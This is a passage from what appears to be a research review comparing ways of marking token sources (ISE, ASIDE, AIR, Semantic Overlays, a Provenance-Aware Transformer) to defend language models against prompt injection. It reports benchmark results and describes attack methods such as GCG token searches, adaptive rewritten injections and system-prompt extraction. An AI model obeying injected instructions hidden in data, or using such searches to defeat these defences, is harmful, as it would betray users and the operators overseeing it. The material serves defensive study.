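ASIDE rotates the vector to a right angle with the original without changing its length. The dot product of the two vectors is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. AIR could begin with the same addition as ISE. If the first layer then turned $(4, -1)$ into $(2, 2)$, AIR would add another vector, perhaps $(-1, 1)$, and pass $(1, 3)$ to the second layer.

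An added vector has less effect when the original vector is large. If "reply" were $(30, 10)$, ISE would move it only to $(31, 8)$. Kariyappa and Suh had a similar problem with Qwen2.5-7B, whose internal vectors are much larger than those of their Llama models. They had to make the initial marks five times as large before the defence worked well.

In two dimensions, another word might already have the embedding $(-1, 3)$, and the model would confuse that word with "reply" marked as data. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and Zverev and colleagues expect instructions and data to fit in different parts of that space. They tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

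The model still has to learn what the change means, so all three methods include further training.

### Separation without attacks in training

Zverev and colleagues measured separation with SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 tasks. Each task has an unrelated extra instruction, such as a simple question, whose answer is easy to recognise. The researchers put it once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is

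$S = P(\text{not answered in data} \mid \text{answered among instructions})$

They fine-tuned six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained an attack. The comparison models had special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part was which, but no marks. The table shows the separation scores of four models.

| Model | Tags and prompt | ISE | ASIDE |
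|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

ASIDE improved separation by 12 to 44 points across all six models. Mistral 7B gained the most, but it also answered the extra instruction less often when it should have (25.3% of the time, down from 45.0%). Its separation score is therefore based on only about a quarter of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on the same measure, and its win rate in a chat test fell from 89.3% to 86.6%. The other models mostly kept their abilities.

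ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On a benchmark built from StruQ's attacks, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1% when the attack text came at the end of the data, and from 45% to 36% when it appeared at both the start and the end, though in the latter case the rate for Llama 2 7B rose slightly. ASIDE achieved these reductions without training the models on attacks, but many simple attacks still worked.

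Wu and colleagues had obtained better results for ISE. In their test on Llama-2-13B, fixed attacks at the end of the data succeeded 49.4% of the time with special tokens and 33.7% with ISE. In a similar test of the same model, Zverev and colleagues found almost no difference, with attacks succeeding 45.3% of the time without ISE and 44.2% with it. The benefit of ISE evidently depends on details of the training.

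Adding attacks to the training data reduced their success rate more than the marks did. Wu and colleagues found that, with this training, the rate fell to 0.8% with special tokens and 0.2% with ISE. When attack text appeared at both ends of the data, an arrangement absent from training, the rates were 17.1% and 9.7%. ISE was thus most useful against attacks that differed from those in training. It had little effect on chat quality, changing win rates by less than two points.

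In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets and tested whether users could extract the system prompt. The model trained on the least specialised data was the most resistant. It was also worse at following instructions in general, and it often revealed only part of the prompt, which the test didn't count as a successful attack.

Other training methods have since outperformed ISE. In *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), a model trained to reason about each instruction in its input refused 90.9% of harmful requests on average, at least 7.4 percentage points more than any other method in the comparison, including ISE.

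### Attackers who can see the weights

An attacker can't forge a source mark by typing, but may be able to find words that counteract it. An attacker who has the model's weights can automate the search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces tokens in the attack with others that make the answer the attacker wants more likely.

Kariyappa and Suh compared three ways of marking sources. They trained each model on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, then on examples with attacks, and then attacked it with a version of GCG. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after preference training.

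| Model | Special tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against any of the methods, so their results barely differed between methods. GCG was more effective when models were trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. On Qwen, it then succeeded in 22.6% of cases against AIR, 36.6% against ISE and 88% against special tokens.

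Marking the source at every layer helped every model, but by very different amounts. The attack search was short, at 50 steps for the supervised models and 200 for the others, so a more persistent attacker might do better. AIR generally preserved chat quality, though Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Kariyappa and Suh tested only single exchanges, not agents or long conversations.

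### Changing a command into information

ISE adds the same vector to every token from a source, whatever the token means. DRIP instead edits each token according to its content, to keep instruction-like text in data from acting as an instruction while preserving the information it contains. If a reader asks the library's assistant to summarise a notice that tells members to return their books by Friday, the assistant should report the deadline without trying to return any books.

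In *CachePrune*, Wang, Wu and colleagues pursue a similar aim by editing the vectors a model stores for the text it has read. They identify neurons associated with following instructions and remove those neurons' contribution from that part of the input.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, trained small networks to make such edits in Qwen3.5-9B. At the input of every layer except the first, a marked token's vector changes as follows:

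$h' = h + f_j(h)$

The network $f_j$ takes the token's current vector as input, so it can make a different change for each token. Unmarked tokens skip this step, and the original model's weights never change. The added networks have about 49 million parameters in total.

For passages with an injected instruction, the training target was the answer the original model gave when the instruction was absent. Other examples asked the model to quote marked text exactly, so that it would not learn to ignore all marked text.

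Penman compared these edits to fixed vectors at every layer, which resemble AIR's marks, and to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a mark.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Separation | Extra instructions answered when they should be | Attacks on access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning without a mark | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fixed vectors at every layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
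| Edits that depend on content | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

A model fine-tuned without any source mark reached nearly the same separation score, so a high score doesn't show that a model uses such a mark. But that model also ignored many legitimate instructions. Models trained with either kind of mark avoided this problem, and the simple vectors gave most of the benefit.

On AgentDojo, where Penman marked every tool result, the attack success rate fell from 12.8% to zero and useful work stayed within one point of the original. When attackers adapted, attacks rewritten by another model succeeded 10.8% of the time, and GCG succeeded on 72% of 50 tasks. Training against such attacks for 300 steps reduced GCG's success rate to 14%.

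### When the model stops reading the data

A model can resist an injection by treating it as information or by ignoring the text that contains it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, point out that tests that measure only security can't distinguish the two, although only the first keeps the content. In Penman's tests, the model quoted all 500 marked passages exactly, which is good evidence that it could still read them.

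Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use a stronger method that makes this loss more likely. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer adds a source vector to each embedding and also changes how much attention one source pays to another. For tokens $i$ and $j$ from sources $r_i$ and $r_j$, the attention score before normalisation is

$a_{ij} = \dfrac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,r_j}$

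The fraction is the usual attention score, based on the tokens' content. The number $B_{r_i,r_j}$ depends only on their sources. It starts strongly negative for attention from the model's answer or the user's message to untrusted text. A value of −10, for example, would reduce that text's weight relative to other text by a factor of about 22,000.

The researchers trained four models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 105,000 general examples, then on 60,200 examples for resisting injections. With the source marks and attention changes, Llama-3-8B followed at most 0.03% of attacks in three unfamiliar test sets. With the same fine-tuning but without the marks and attention changes, it followed 0.3% to 8.6%. The GCG attack succeeded 1.4% of the time against the full system and 50.7% of the time against the original model. In chat, judges preferred the modified Llama's answers to the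 original's about half the time, but the modified Mistral's win rate was only 42.7%.

These figures don't measure how much legitimate information the assistant loses when text is marked as untrusted. In the training examples, the injected instruction was marked as untrusted but the passage around it was marked as trusted. Real software can't identify which line contains the attack, so it would have to mark the library's entire opening-hours page as untrusted, and the assistant might then be unable to find the closing time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system also suppresses legitimate untrusted text. The chat test couldn't measure this loss because it used ordinary open-ended requests.

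The researchers also set all the attention changes to zero in the trained model but left the source vectors in place. On SEP tasks, Llama then followed injected instructions 72.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the original model, so it wasn't using the source vectors to resist attacks. Source vectors might still work by themselves. The attention changes blocked untrusted text throughout the second stage of training, so training put little pressure on the model to learn another way to resist it.

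### Does the mark outweigh the writing style?

In ordinary models, users' messages kept most of their Userness score when Ye and colleagues put them inside tool tags. A successful source mark should bring that score close to zero, even if the text reads exactly like a user's message.

The most relevant measurements on marked models come from Zverev and colleagues, who trained probes to distinguish instructions from data. Half of the data fields in their examples contained instructions, which made style a less reliable clue. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a probe was 100% accurate before the first layer, and later layers preserved the distinction better than in the other versions. With ISE, accuracy also began at 100% but fell in later layers to about the level of a model without marks. This drop supports AIR's use of repeated marks.

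They also measured how often a token's activations resembled those of an instruction. Without marks, 39% of the tokens in injected commands did, compared with 12% of all data tokens. With ASIDE, the figures were 15% and 5%. Injected commands still looked more like instructions than other data did, so style still had an effect. Part of the decrease may come from the measurement. For the ASIDE model, the researchers rotated the non-instruction examples used to fit the classifier, so the classifier could have learned to detect the rotation.

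To test whether the mark affects behaviour, Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from the injected words without moving or rewording them. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. The mark therefore reduced these failures but didn't prevent all of them.

An experiment by Penman suggests that a mark can override strong evidence in the text, although it concerned programming languages rather than speakers. He trained a mark that meant "this code is Python" and applied it to code written in Racket. When asked to copy the code, the model rewrote it in Python.

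No published study seems to have used Ye and colleagues' role probes on a model with source marks. Researchers could do this by fitting the probes on neutral text under each mark, then applying them to real user messages that the software had marked as tool results. For future work, *steering role confusion* suggests a related defence for ordinary models, in which software would look for unusually high Userness in tool text and reduce it by steering.

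### Few sources have their own marks

A mark for every token doesn't mean a mark for every source. The table shows which kinds of text each method distinguishes.

| Method | Kinds of text with separate marks |
|---|---|
| ISE | system message, user's message, data, model's output |
| ASIDE | instructions, data |
| AIR | system and user instructions together, data, model's output |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | system message, model's output, user's message and trusted data together, untrusted data |
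| Semantic Overlays, as an injection defence | untrusted text; all other text has no mark |

Even ISE used fewer marks in one of its main tests, where Wu and colleagues combined the system and user instructions. DRIP separates instructions from data. None of these methods gave saved memories, tool descriptions or messages from other agents their own marks. Wu and colleagues suggested separate marks for tools and web pages, and Zhang and colleagues suggested more levels of trust, but neither group tested these ideas. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

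Most of these marks record a decision about authority more than the source of the text. Penman's mark, for instance, means that the model should not execute instructions in the marked text. If a librarian asks the assistant to follow a colleague's to-do list, the software would have to leave the whole list unmarked, including any instruction an outsider had added. With a separate mark for files, the model could recognize the list as a file and still judge whether the librarian had delegated authority to it. The model would need training to distinguish source from authority.

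Tool descriptions fit neither an instruction mark nor a data mark well, because they contain instructions the model needs but may come from an outsider. The methods also rank the model's own output differently. AIR gives it the lowest rank, while the Provenance-Aware Transformer puts it just below the system message and above the user. A separate output mark could help a model identify an approval as its own output, but none of these studies tested that case.

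### Correct marks need correct records

The software needs a record of where text came from before it can mark the tokens. In ASIDE, the company running an email assistant labels the user's request as instructions and every email as data. This works while the request and the emails remain separate. If the assistant saves a stranger's claim to memory without its label, the software may later put the wrong mark on every token of it. A model trained to rely on marks over writing style would then be less likely to treat the claim as suspect.

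Pasted text also remains difficult to label, because the software may not detect where a pasted article begins. The user could attach the article as a separate file, or the website could provide a box for quoted text.

The source also becomes harder to track when the model writes a summary. ISE would mark the summary as model output, even if every fact in it came from a web page. To preserve the page's lower authority, the software would need to record the summary's sources, as CaMeL does for values in its programs, and choose the mark based on that record.
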